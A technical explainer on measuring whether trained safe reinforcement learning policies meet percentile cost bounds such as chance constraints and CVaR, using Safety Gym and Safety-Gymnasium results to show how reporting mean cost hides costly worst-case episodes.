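# Measuring whether trained safe reinforcement learning policies satisfy percentile cost bounds

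## Percentile cost bounds and the benchmarks that test them

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward from an environment, usually a simulated one. Safe reinforcement learning adds a cost signal, which records undesirable behaviour such as a robot driving into an obstacle, and requires the agent to earn reward while keeping cost under a limit. Most work applies the limit to average cost. A percentile cost bound instead caps either how often an episode exceeds the limit or the average cost of the worst few per cent of episodes. To find out whether a trained agent meets such a bound, researchers run it for many episodes and examine the resulting costs.

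OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a widely used benchmark, illustrates why cost is kept separate from reward with the example of a self-driving car. The car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine before training and the fares are high enough, reckless driving can be the most profitable policy. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead sets an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

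### Episode cost and the constraint on its mean

The standard formal model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At each time step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a reward and a cost and moves to a new state. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions: it assigns each state a probability distribution over actions. An episode is one complete run, from a random starting state until the environment terminates it or a time limit H expires. If c_t is the cost at step t and the episode lasts T steps, the episode cost is

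$$C = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t, \qquad T \le H.$$

The starting state varies from run to run, and the policy and the environment may add randomness of their own. One policy therefore has a whole distribution of episode costs. The usual CMDP problem constrains only the mean of that distribution. With R for the total reward of an episode and d for the budget, it is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d.$$

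*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), which introduced Safety Gym, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the common formalism for the field. It mentions constraints on tail risk as possible extensions, but its experiments constrain the mean cost. A common way to train under a mean constraint is to penalise cost according to the gap between the estimated mean and the cost limit d. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) points out that two policies with the same mean cost produce the same gap, however differently their costs are spread across episodes.

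Many training algorithms use a discounted cost, in which later steps count for less. The definitions below hold for both discounted and undiscounted sums, but C here always means the undiscounted total.

### Violation probability, VaR and CVaR

The violation probability of a policy is P(C > d), the chance that a single episode costs more than the budget. A chance constraint caps it at a tail level α:

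$$P(C > d) \le \alpha.$$

With α = 0.1, at most one episode in ten may exceed the budget. The inequality is strict, so an episode costing exactly 25 complies with a budget of 25. Ray and colleagues write their example of a chance constraint with "≥", which would make the same episode a violation. This difference matters when costs are whole numbers.

Value at risk (VaR) expresses the same idea in units of cost. It is the smallest level that at most a fraction α of episodes exceed, that is, the (1 − α) percentile:

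$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) = \inf\{\eta : P(C > \eta) \le \alpha\}.$$

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, use this definition and note that the chance constraint is equivalent to VaR ≤ d. If at most a fraction α of episodes have costs above d, then d belongs to the set in the formula, so the infimum of that set, VaR, is at most d. Conversely, if VaR ≤ d, then P(C > d) ≤ P(C > VaR) ≤ α, because P(C > η) never rises as η grows and the infimum itself belongs to the set.

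VaR has an obvious limitation as a safety measure. Once an episode lies beyond the percentile, VaR does not depend on whether it costs slightly more or forty times more. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does, because it is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. Writing F⁻¹(u) for the quantile function of C (the cost that a fraction u of episodes stay at or below),

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F^{-1}(u)\,du.$$

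CVaR is often described as "the average cost of episodes beyond VaR", which is accurate for smooth distributions but can be badly wrong for discrete ones. Suppose a policy's episodes cost 0 with probability 0.95 and 100 with probability 0.05, and let α = 0.1. VaR is then 0. The integral definition of CVaR gives the correct value of 50, because half of the worst tenth of episodes cost 100 and the other half cost 0. Averaging over episodes that cost more than VaR gives 100 instead, and averaging over episodes that cost at least VaR gives 5.

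A second formula for CVaR, due to Rockafellar and Uryasev, gives the same number without any reference to quantiles:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{\eta}\ \Big(\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\eta)^+\big]\Big), \qquad (x)^+ = \max(0, x).$$

The expectation is the average amount by which episode costs exceed a trial level η, with episodes below η counting as zero. VaR is always one of the values of η that attain the minimum. This form is convenient because it turns a tail statement into an ordinary expectation, and because any η gives a value at or above the true CVaR.

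Papers define the CVaR level in two ways. Tetteh and Fleming, like Tangri and Calliess, use the fraction of episodes in the tail, so CVaR at 0.1 is the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes. Others use the confidence level and call the same quantity CVaR at 0.9. Confusing the two can change whether a policy appears to meet its budget. Suppose 90 of a policy's 100 episodes cost 0 and the other 10 cost 100. CVaR at 0.9 is 100 if 0.9 is the confidence level, but about 11 if it is the tail fraction, so with a budget of 25 the policy fails under the first definition and passes under the second. All CVaR levels here are tail fractions.

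### How the bounds relate

Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy with 90 free episodes and 10 that cost 100 each. Its mean cost is 10, within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten costs four times the budget, and CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100. The Rockafellar–Uryasev form gives the same value, since its objective is η + 10 × 0.1 × (100 − η) = 100 for any η between 0 and 100 and is larger outside that range.

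A CVaR bound is the strictest of the three. CVaR is the average of the quantile function from 1 − α to 1. Because the quantile function never decreases, this average is at least its value at 1 − α, which is VaR, and at least its average from 0 to 1, which is the mean. If CVaR is at most d, then VaR and the mean are also at most d, and the chance constraint holds. Tangri and Calliess accordingly describe the CVaR constraint as a "safe approximation" of the chance constraint. Every policy that satisfies the CVaR constraint also satisfies the chance constraint, but the CVaR constraint excludes some policies that satisfy the chance constraint.

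Neither implication holds in reverse, as four invented policies show. In each row, the proportions in 100 episodes are taken as the policy's exact distribution, with d = 25 and α = 0.1.

| Episode costs | Mean | Violation probability | VaR | CVaR | Bounds satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 cost 0, 10 cost 100 | 10 | 10% | 0 | 100 | mean, chance |
| 89 cost 0, 11 cost 100 | 11 | 11% | 100 | 100 | mean |
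| 95 cost 0, 5 cost 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 0 | 500 | chance |
| 90 cost 5, 8 cost 20, 2 cost 40 | 6.9 | 2% | 5 | 24 | mean, chance, CVaR |

The 90/10 policy meets both the mean constraint and the chance constraint but exceeds the CVaR bound by a factor of four. One more bad episode in a hundred moves VaR from 0 to 100 and leaves CVaR unchanged, so a single episode can decide whether a policy near the boundary meets the chance constraint. A CVaR bound does not require every episode to stay within budget. In the last row, two of the hundred episodes cost 40, but lower-cost episodes in the worst tenth offset them.

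The mean does limit CVaR from above, though loosely. Episode costs are never negative, so setting η = 0 in the Rockafellar–Uryasev form gives

$$\mathbb{E}[C] \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{\alpha}.$$

At α = 0.1, the CVaR is at most ten times the mean, so a policy with a true mean cost of 2.5 or less satisfies a CVaR bound of 25 whatever its cost distribution. If the true mean is between 2.5 and 25, the mean alone does not determine whether the policy satisfies the bound.

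A CVaR-constrained agent is trained to maximise reward subject to CVaR ≤ d instead of the mean constraint. Calling an agent CVaR-constrained does not show that its trained policy meets the bound. During training, such agents often rely on an estimate of discounted future cost from the current state, which Tetteh and Fleming stress is not interchangeable with the CVaR of complete episodes. In their tests, one established agent of this type, WCSAC (worst-case soft actor-critic), met the CVaR bound on two of four simulated locomotion tasks and missed it on the other two.

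### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Most of the relevant published tests of safe reinforcement learning agents use one of two related suites. OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019. In each of its environments, a robot moves through a cluttered area and performs a task. The robot is a Point (a simple body that turns and drives on a plane), a Car with two driven wheels, or a four-legged Doggo. The task is to reach a series of goal positions (Goal), press a series of highlighted buttons (Button), or push a box to a series of targets (Push). Each combination of robot and task has three levels. Level 0 has no unsafe elements, level 1 has some, and level 2 has many. An environment's name gives its robot, task, and level, so PointGoal1 is the Point robot on the Goal task at level 1. The 18 environments at levels 1 and 2 have safety constraints.

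Among the unsafe elements, hazards are circles on the ground that the robot can move through, but it incurs a cost while inside them. Vases are fragile objects, pillars are rigid obstacles, and gremlins are moving objects that the robot must avoid. In the Button task, pressing the wrong button also counts as unsafe. Not every element in a scene incurs a cost; for example, PointGoal1 contains one vase that the robot can hit without penalty.

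Safety Gym draws a new layout at the start of every episode, and this is the design choice that matters most for measuring the tail of the cost distribution. Ray and colleagues did this to stop agents from memorising a route. Because some layouts are harder than others, even a deterministic policy has a spread of episode costs.

By default, each step costs 1 if the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues use 1,000-step episodes and set d = 25, which allows unsafe behavior in 2.5% of steps on average. They leave the threshold to the human designer and the constraint function to the algorithm, so the environments need no changes to test a percentile bound. Tetteh and Fleming apply the same threshold of 25 to CVaR at α = 0.1 and call a policy that meets it "tail-safe". That threshold is a convention, and a designer could reasonably set a different budget for the worst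 tenth of episodes than for the average episode.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt and extended the suite as *Safety-Gymnasium* after the original's link to the MuJoCo physics simulator stopped receiving updates in 2021. On the *Safe Navigation* page, the maintainers describe the original as widely used but unmaintained. The new suite keeps the navigation tasks and adds robots, camera-based tasks and multi-agent tasks. The original returned the cost with other diagnostic information, but Safety-Gymnasium returns it at each step as a separate value alongside the reward, so an evaluator can add it up directly. The Goal task still ends after 1,000 steps, and the documentation specifies uniformly random positions and rotations for the robot and the objects.

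The other addition that matters for tail bounds is a set of velocity tasks, in which simulated bodies such as Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d earn reward for moving fast. Each step costs 1 if the body's speed exceeds a set limit and 0 otherwise, and there are no obstacles to place. Ji and colleagues kept the cost limit of 25 when they compared algorithms across both task families, and they reported average episode costs.

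### What episode costs look like

In the velocity tasks, each step costs 0 or 1 and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so an episode's total cost is a whole number between 0 and 1,000. If an episode stops early, for example when a Hopper falls over, its maximum cost is the number of steps it lasted. In the navigation tasks, the maximum depends on how costs are counted. In Ray and colleagues' experiments, an unsafe step has a cost of 1 regardless of how many elements are involved, so the maximum is still 1,000. Tetteh and Fleming add up separate zero-or-one signals for each kind of element, so a step that touches a hazard and a vase costs 2, and the maximum is 1,000 times the number of signals. Either way, the cost has a known maximum, which some statistical guarantees require.

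Many episodes have zero cost. A robot that stays under its speed limit incurs no cost however long it runs, and a navigation layout that leaves a clear path to the goals may never bring the robot near a hazard. Other episodes have high costs because cost accrues per step, so a robot that stays in a hazard for 300 steps incurs a cost of 300. Tetteh and Fleming tracked cumulative cost through 40 episodes for one policy per task and found that the highest-cost navigation episodes accumulated violations over substantial parts of the run.

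On PointPush1, one of their agents had a mean cost of 20 and a CVaR at α = 0.1 of 204, which means that almost all of its cost fell in the worst tenth of its episodes. The reported ratio of CVaR to mean is 10.2. Non-negative costs cannot produce a ratio above 10 at this tail level, so the excess must come from rounding (a mean of 20.4 would be reported as 20).

Cost distributions have different shapes on other tasks. In the same experiments, a policy on HalfCheetah had two separate clusters of episodes, one low-cost and one high-cost, while costs on PointButton1 were spread more evenly. A Gaussian fits none of these distributions well, and Tangri and Calliess report that a Gaussian tail underestimated the risk in their own experiments.

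## What mean cost hides, and what published evaluations report

Researchers usually report only the average cost over episodes, so most published evaluations don't show the uneven cost distributions described above. This convention began as a sensible way to compare training algorithms, but recent measurements of complete episodes show how much it can hide about a particular policy's worst episodes.

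### How mean cost became the standard statistic

Before Safety Gym, some researchers plotted expected cost during training and preferred algorithms with fewer or smaller spikes, while others counted how often an agent entered an undesired state. Ray and colleagues proposed three standard metrics and tracked them throughout training: the average return (total reward) of an episode, the average cost of an episode, and the cost rate, which is the total cost since the start of training divided by the number of steps taken.

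The cost rate measures the harm an agent does while it learns. Ray and colleagues preferred it to measures of excess cost because it includes every unsafe step, not only those beyond the limit, and allows a rough comparison between runs of different lengths. With 1,000-step episodes and a budget of 25, a run whose average episode met the budget has a cost rate of at most 0.025. They acknowledged that a run with large swings in cost can have the same cost rate as a steady run, although the steady run is clearly better. Similarly, mean episode cost doesn't show how much cost varies between the episodes of a single policy.

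Their ranking rules gave the mean a decisive role. Any agent that meets the mean constraint outranks any agent that fails it. To compare algorithms across environments, they also defined a normalised violation. With C̄ for an agent's mean episode cost and C̄_PPO for that of an unconstrained agent trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, it is

$$\bar M = \frac{\max(0,\ \bar C - d)}{\max(10^{-6},\ \bar C_{\mathrm{PPO}} - d)}.$$

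The numerator is zero whenever the mean is within budget. A policy with a cost of 19 in every episode therefore scores zero, and so does a policy with a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 190 in each of the other 10.

Across the 18 constrained environments, the average violation was 0.026 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.593 for constrained policy optimization (CPO). PPO-Lagrangian adds a cost penalty to PPO and raises it while the mean cost exceeds the budget, whereas CPO calculates a new penalty at each update. Ray and colleagues concluded that Lagrangian methods "more-or-less reliably enforce constraints", but this conclusion is about mean cost.

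Ji and colleagues followed the same convention in Safety-Gymnasium. Their tables give each algorithm's mean episode cost divided by the limit of 25, so a value above 1.00 is a violation. The figures come from 10 evaluation iterations over 3 seeds. Their software library logs the variance of cost during training, but the tables contain only means. The paper comes closest to showing a distribution in a bar chart that sorts costs into bands from "Strongly Safe" to "Strongly Unsafe". PPO-Lagrangian has more of its costs in the two extreme bands than CPO does, which suggests that algorithms differ in spread as well as in average.

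Averaging over tasks can hide failures too. Ji and colleagues write that all the safe algorithms kept average costs within the limit on the velocity tasks. But TRPO-Lagrangian, which adds the same kind of penalty to trust region policy optimization (TRPO), has a cost 2.38 times the limit on the Humanoid velocity task. The statement is true of this algorithm only on average across the six velocity tasks, where its mean ratio of cost to limit is 0.98. The implementation can also change whether an algorithm's mean cost meets the limit. On PointGoal1, PPO-Lagrangian's cost is 1.50 times the limit in Ji and colleagues' code and 0.77 times the limit in OpenAI's earlier code.

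*OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), which describes another software library from the same group, gives a standard deviation beside each mean cost. Some of these deviations are larger than the means. On PointGoal2, for example, the algorithm CUP (constrained update projection) has a cost of 107.30 ± 204.26.

A standard deviation taken over individual episodes would be valuable, because it limits CVaR. Suppose that the worst tenth of episodes cost, on average, an amount a more than the mean. The other nine tenths must then average a/9 below the mean. The gap between these two groups alone contributes 0.1a² + 0.9(a/9)² = a²/9 to the variance σ², so a is at most 3σ and

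$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(C) \le \mathbb{E}[C] + 3\sigma.$$

OmniSafe reports a cost of 3.44 ± 4.77 for PPO-Lagrangian on HalfCheetah, which would give a CVaR of at most 17.8, within a budget of 25. On PointGoal1, it reports 25.80 ± 34.99, which would allow a CVaR as high as 131.

It is unclear whether the published deviations support this calculation. For a neighbouring table of rewards, Ji and colleagues report computing the mean and deviation from 10 assessment iterations across several random seeds, which mixes the spread between episodes with the spread between trained policies. In the OmniSafe cost results, unconstrained TRPO and PPO agents on PointGoal1 have similar returns (27.20 and 25.44) and similar mean costs (45.88 and 55.72), but their cost deviations are 11.27 and 35.55. TRPO may behave more consistently, or the two columns may group episodes differently.

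### The tails of standard agents on navigation tasks

Tetteh and Fleming measured the tail directly. They ran the final policy from each training run for 100 new episodes, each with a fresh layout. The policy always took its average action instead of sampling one. They averaged the ten highest episode costs to estimate CVaR at α = 0.1. They computed each statistic separately for every run, then averaged it across runs, usually three.

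The first set of tests covered five algorithms that constrain mean cost: CPO, the Lagrangian versions of PPO, TRPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), and FOCOPS, which solves for a constrained policy update and then projects it back onto the neural network's parameters. The cost budget was 25 in every test.

| Task | Algorithm | Mean cost | CVaR | CVaR ÷ budget | Return | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
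| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 47 | 110 | 4.4 | 25.7 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 48 | 116 | 4.6 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 52 | 134 | 5.4 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 19 | 139 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 55 | 229 | 9.2 | 10.2 | 4 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 87 | 350 | 14.0 | 7.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 51 | 455 | 18.2 | 0.0 | 1 |
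| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 86 | 246 | 9.8 | 11.1 | 3 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 79 | 353 | 14.1 | 5.2 | 2 |

None of the nine results meets the CVaR bound, and the worst tenth of episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Eight of the nine also have a mean cost above the budget, so mean cost alone would have been enough to reject them, though CVaR shows how severe the failure is.

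CPO on PointGoal1 is the exception. Its mean cost of 19 is within budget, but its CVaR is 139. Because it alone meets the mean constraint on that task, Ray and colleagues' rule would rank it above the other four algorithms, although three of them have a lower CVaR. Its return was only 2.9, compared with about 25 for the best performers. The mean cost is an average over three runs, so individual runs may have exceeded the budget.

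Short training may explain some of the high mean costs. Tetteh and Fleming trained for one million steps, whereas Ray and colleagues used ten million for the same robot, as did the OmniSafe experiments on these tasks. OmniSafe's TRPO-Lagrangian agent on PointGoal1 has a mean cost of 23 and a return of 18.5, compared with 47 and 25.7 in Tetteh and Fleming's results. Longer training could also lower the tails, but these results do not show by how much.

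In a second set of tests, Tetteh and Fleming added OQ-SAC (optimistic quantile-CVaR soft actor-critic), which they adapted from earlier work. During training, it penalises the predicted upper tail of future cost and shifts its exploratory actions towards those that look promising for both reward and cost. They compared it with SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal2, PointButton1, CarButton1 and PointPush1. No method met the CVaR bound on any of these tasks. CVaR ranged from 76 to 475, and no method's mean return exceeded 8.

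The gap between mean and tail cost is widest on PointPush1, where OQ-SAC had a mean cost of 20, within budget, and the CVaR of 204 mentioned earlier. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean of only 8 and a CVaR of 76, close to 80, the highest value possible with a mean of 8. Both agents earned a return of about zero, so in these two sets of tests, every navigation result with a mean within budget came from a robot that did little of its task. The results show that a policy can have a low mean cost and a very high tail cost, but they don't show this for a robot that performed its task well.

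A natural response to a bad tail is to tighten the constraint. Tetteh and Fleming tried four ways of doing so on PointGoal1:

- They learned which states allow the robot to avoid violations, and maximised reward only in those.
- They gave the robot a running balance of its remaining budget, and penalised it once it had overspent.
- They adjusted the cost penalty using the ten most recent training episodes. One version used their CVaR at α = 0.1, which for ten episodes is the cost of the single worst one.
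- They predicted a distribution of future cost for each state and action, and penalised its upper tail.

As the penalties grew, return fell towards zero, but CVaR stayed above about 130. None of the 17 policies evaluated after training, one of them unconstrained, met the bound. Each configuration had only one training seed, so the evidence for any single configuration is thin, though the same pattern appeared in all four families. Evaluators need to look at return and CVaR together, because a robot that has almost stopped pursuing its goals can still have very high-cost episodes.

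### Locomotion gives different results

Several policies passed on the velocity tasks. Each cell in the table below gives mean cost and then CVaR at α = 0.1, both averaged over three seeds, or five for OQ-SAC on Walker2d.

| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0 / 0 | 308 / 597 | 548 / 581 |
| Hopper | 0.1 / 1.0 | 70 / 97 | 7.5 / 18 |
| Ant | 0.9 / 0.9 | 2.9 / 6.1 | 4.1 / 15 |
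| Walker2d | 2.4 / 10.7 | 1.6 / 6.8 | 52 / 54 |

Tetteh and Fleming count a method as safe on a task only if every seed's policy has a CVaR of at most 25. OQ-SAC passes on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant. On Walker2d one of its five policies has a CVaR of 28.3, so it fails there despite an average of 10.7. SAC-Lagrangian passes on Ant and Walker2d.

PPO-Lagrangian passes on none of the four tasks. Its average CVaR on Hopper and Ant is below 25, but at least one seed on each task produced a policy with a CVaR above 25. Averaging across seeds can hide an unsafe policy, just as averaging across episodes hides an unsafe episode.

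The gap between mean and tail cost is smaller where failures are common, so the mean is least informative when a few episodes account for most of the cost. SAC-Lagrangian's CVaR on HalfCheetah is 1.9 times its mean. One such policy exceeded a cost of 250, ten times the budget, in 85 of 200 episodes, so the problem is already visible in the mean. In the four navigation tasks, by contrast, the CVaR of OQ-SAC and SAC-Lagrangian is 4.0 to 10.2 times the mean.

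Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a policy can control the tail of its cost distribution when episodes that are both safe and productive are frequent. The OQ-SAC policies they examined stayed within budget in 100% of HalfCheetah episodes and 99.5% of Walker2d episodes, with median returns above 2,900 in those episodes. On PointButton1, OQ-SAC earned a high return in some safe episodes, but only 7% of its episodes were safe. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes earned almost no return.

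They present this pattern as an association. Each locomotion task had at least one method that passed, and no method passed on any navigation task, so the data cannot separate the effect of frequent safe episodes from other differences between the two kinds of task.

### When the percentile and CVaR criteria disagree

Tetteh and Fleming varied difficulty within one task by changing the number of hazards in PointGoal1. They trained one OQ-SAC agent for each setting, all with the same seed, and ran each trained policy for 100 episodes.

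| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | CVaR at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

All five policies fail the CVaR bound, but if we ignore sampling error, two of the policies satisfy the chance constraint at α = 0.1, which allows up to ten of the 100 episodes to go over budget. The two-hazard policy is the clearer example, with six episodes over budget and a CVaR of 116.

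From the table, the ten worst episodes cost 1,162 in total. Four of them were within budget, so together they cost at most 100. The other six therefore averaged between 177 and 194 each, seven to eight times the budget. A chance constraint would give the same result if those six had cost 26 each.

The one-hazard policy failed more often but much less severely. Ten of its 100 episodes exceeded the budget, and those ten cost 40.9 on average. It also performed its task well, with a return of 27.9. Its mean cost is not in the table, but it cannot be above 26.6, the value if the other 90 episodes had each cost 25. The true mean is probably much lower, since many of those 90 would have to cost nearly 25 to bring it close to 25. This is the most likely example in the data of a competent policy that meets both the mean and chance constraints but fails on CVaR. One more episode over budget would have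 violated the chance constraint.

The four-hazard and sixteen-hazard policies show the same pattern at a higher failure rate. They stayed within budget in 62% and 63% of episodes, but their CVaRs were 82 and 397. Reporting only the share of safe episodes would make them look almost equally safe.

The table is weak evidence about the effect of hazards because each setting has only one seed. The two-hazard agent did not learn the task, although the agents with one, four and eight hazards did. The disagreement between the criteria does not depend on that trend, because it comes from each policy's measured episode costs.

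### What recent papers report

Researchers who train policies to limit tail cost do not always report tail cost. Tetteh and Fleming describe two recent methods that train this way. Safe Langevin soft actor-critic (SL-SAC), by Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), uses the CVaR of recent episodes to set its cost penalty, but its main results tables give mean episode cost. The evaluation of optimistic risk-averse actor-critic (ORAC), the agent from which OQ-SAC derives, by McCarthy and colleagues (2025), includes CVaR after training, at α = 0.5 and α = 0.25, for ORAC, SAC-Lagrangian and WCSAC.

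| Work | Cost constraint in training | Cost statistic reported | Tail level α | Tasks and sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues, Safety Gym | mean | mean, cost rate | none | 18 environments, 3 seeds |
| Ji and colleagues, Safety-Gymnasium | mean | mean ÷ limit | none | 10 evaluation iterations, 3 seeds |
| Ji and colleagues, OmniSafe | mostly mean | mean ± standard deviation | none | velocity and navigation tasks, d = 25 |
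| McCarthy and colleagues, ORAC | CVaR | CVaR | 0.5 and 0.25 | modified PointGoal1 and PointButton1, 400 steps, d = 10 |
| Keswani and colleagues, SL-SAC | CVaR | mean in main tables | none | Safety-Gymnasium tasks |
| Tetteh and Fleming | mean or CVaR | mean and CVaR | 0.1 | 8 main tasks, 100 episodes per run, mostly 3 seeds |

The ORAC figures do not translate directly into a verdict at α = 0.1. The budget of 10 over 400 steps allows the same share of unsafe steps as 25 over 1,000, namely 2.5%. The tail level is more lenient, however, because the worst quarter of episodes includes cheaper ones than the worst tenth. Since costs are never negative, the worst tenth cannot cost more in total than the worst quarter, which gives

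$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(C) \le \frac{0.25}{0.1}\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.25}(C) = 2.5\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.25}(C).$$

A policy that just meets a budget of 10 at α = 0.25 could therefore have a CVaR as high as 25 at α = 0.1. If it just met the budget at α = 0.5 instead, that CVaR could be as high as 50.

By the limits given earlier, at α = 0.1 a policy violates the CVaR bound if its mean cost exceeds the budget and satisfies it if its mean cost is at most a tenth of the budget. Between these two values, a table of means can't establish which is the case.

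Ji and colleagues' main Safety-Gymnasium table covers eight constrained algorithms on 26 single-agent tasks, or 208 results. Taking the published figures as exact, 91 exceed the mean limit and so fail the CVaR bound too. Another 23 are at or below a tenth of the limit, so their CVaR, averaged over seeds, is within budget, though several of these come from robots that earned almost no reward. The table does not include enough information to determine whether the remaining 94 meet the CVaR bound, and these are most of the 117 results that meet the mean limit.

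### Whether the test is fair to mean-constrained agents

There is a strong argument that it is unfair to judge an agent by a bound it was never trained to meet. Suppose that an algorithm solves the mean-constrained problem perfectly on a task where more risk brings more reward. The agent will use its whole budget, so its mean cost will be exactly 25, and its CVaR will exceed 25 unless every episode costs exactly 25. An agent that does what its designers asked will therefore almost always fail a CVaR bound with the same budget, so its failure does not show that the algorithm works badly.

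The test evaluates a policy, not the algorithm that produced it. Someone who plans to deploy a robot needs to know the cost of its worst tenth of episodes, whatever the training objective was. The training objective also doesn't reliably predict the result. SAC-Lagrangian passed on Ant and Walker2d even though it constrains only the mean, while WCSAC, which trains against a tail estimate, failed on Walker2d and Hopper.

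Tetteh and Fleming also removed the tail penalty from OQ-SAC so that it penalised only the mean of its predicted cost. This version still passed on every seed for HalfCheetah and Hopper. On Hopper its average return was 1,246, against 877 for the full agent, although returns varied widely between seeds.

The objection is reasonable when someone uses the test to compare algorithms. A mean-constrained algorithm should then be allowed to train toward a stricter mean. Tetteh and Fleming tried this with one seed, using training budgets of 25, 10 and 5 and testing every policy against a CVaR limit of 25. SAC-Lagrangian passed on HalfCheetah with a training budget of 10 and on Hopper with a budget of 5. PPO-Lagrangian passed on Hopper with a budget of 5 but failed on HalfCheetah with all three budgets.

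The stricter target can reduce reward. The SAC-Lagrangian policy that met the bound on HalfCheetah earned 1,693, while OQ-SAC averaged 2,868 over three seeds. The SAC-Lagrangian runs used only one seed per setting, so they show that a lower training budget can produce a policy that meets the bound, but not how reliably.

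## Choosing the policy, the episodes and the cost to measure

Before computing a mean or a CVaR, an evaluator has to decide which cost to add up, which version of the policy to run, which episodes to count and how far into the tail to measure. Any of these decisions can change whether a policy meets its budget. A poor choice often shows in the results, for example as costs that never exceed a certain value or a spread of exactly zero.

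### Episode totals and critic estimates

Most safe reinforcement learning agents train a cost critic, a neural network that takes a state and an action and predicts the cost still to come. The critic discounts that cost, so a cost k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is slightly below 1. Tetteh and Fleming train their own agent, OQ-SAC, with γ = 0.99 but evaluate every policy on the undiscounted total cost of each episode.

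The two quantities have different scales. If a step costs at most 1, the largest possible discounted cost of a 1,000-step episode is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{999} 0.99^t = \frac{1-0.99^{1000}}{1-0.99} \approx 100,$$

compared with an undiscounted maximum of 1,000. A robot that behaves unsafely in 2.5% of its steps, spread evenly, has an undiscounted cost of 25 and a discounted cost of about 2.5. Comparing a discounted figure with the usual budget of 25 therefore allows about ten times as much unsafe behaviour.

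Multiplying the discounted figure by ten does not fix this, because the discount also depends on timing. A robot that spends the first 300 steps in a hazard has a discounted cost of 95. If it spends 300 steps there starting at step 500, the discounted cost is 0.6. The undiscounted cost is 300 either way. If even reckless policies never exceed a cost of 100 on a task with one unit of cost per step, the table probably reports discounted costs.

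Some critics predict a whole distribution of future cost, so it is tempting to read the CVaR straight from the critic and save the evaluation episodes. This would fail even with a perfect critic and no discount. A critic's CVaR describes the cost from one particular state, whereas the bound concerns episodes from all starting states together. Writing s₀ for the starting state,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C \mid s_0)\big].$$

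This follows from the Rockafellar–Uryasev form. Each starting state has its own best value of η on the right, while a single η has to serve every starting state on the left, so the left side cannot be lower than the right. It can be much larger. Suppose a deterministic policy faces ten equally likely layouts and incurs a cost of 0 on nine of them and 100 on the tenth. A perfect critic that could identify the layout would give a CVaR of 0 for each of the nine and 100 for the tenth, which averages 10, whereas the CVaR of the episodes at α = 0.1 is 100.

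Real critics are also inaccurate. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) uses a cost critic to steer an agent towards nearby actions with lower predicted cost. The paper acknowledges that the critic's predictions can be offset from the true cost, which shifts the threshold at which an action counts as safe. It therefore subtracts a correction based on the difference between the critic's average prediction and the average cost of recently completed episodes. Liu, Zhang and Cong call this a heuristic because the two averages cover different states and remaining horizons. The correction is a single number for a whole batch of states, so it can fix an error in the average but not in the shape of the tail.

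Other details of training also make a critic's CVaR differ from the one under test. OQ-SAC's cost critics each predict 16 quantiles, and the agent penalises the average of the largest four, which corresponds to α = 0.25 rather than 0.1. The critics also predict cost beyond the time limit, which no evaluation episode includes. In the same experiments, WCSAC penalised a Gaussian estimate of CVaR at α = 0.1, yet its measured CVaR averaged 34 on Walker2d and 180 on Hopper. The weight on that penalty was fixed, which may explain part of the miss, so these results do not isolate the critic's error.

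Discounting is harmless when the budget is zero, because costs are never negative and so the discounted sum is zero exactly when the undiscounted sum is zero. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025), for example, trains agents to avoid all cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does without a discount by constraining the expected undiscounted cost over a fixed horizon. For any positive budget on episode cost, the evaluator should add up the raw costs of complete episodes.

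### Sampled actions, mean actions and checkpoints

In the tasks discussed here, a trained policy usually outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian and samples its action from that distribution. The spread helps the agent explore during training. At evaluation, the software can keep sampling or, as in Tetteh and Fleming's tests, always take the mean action.

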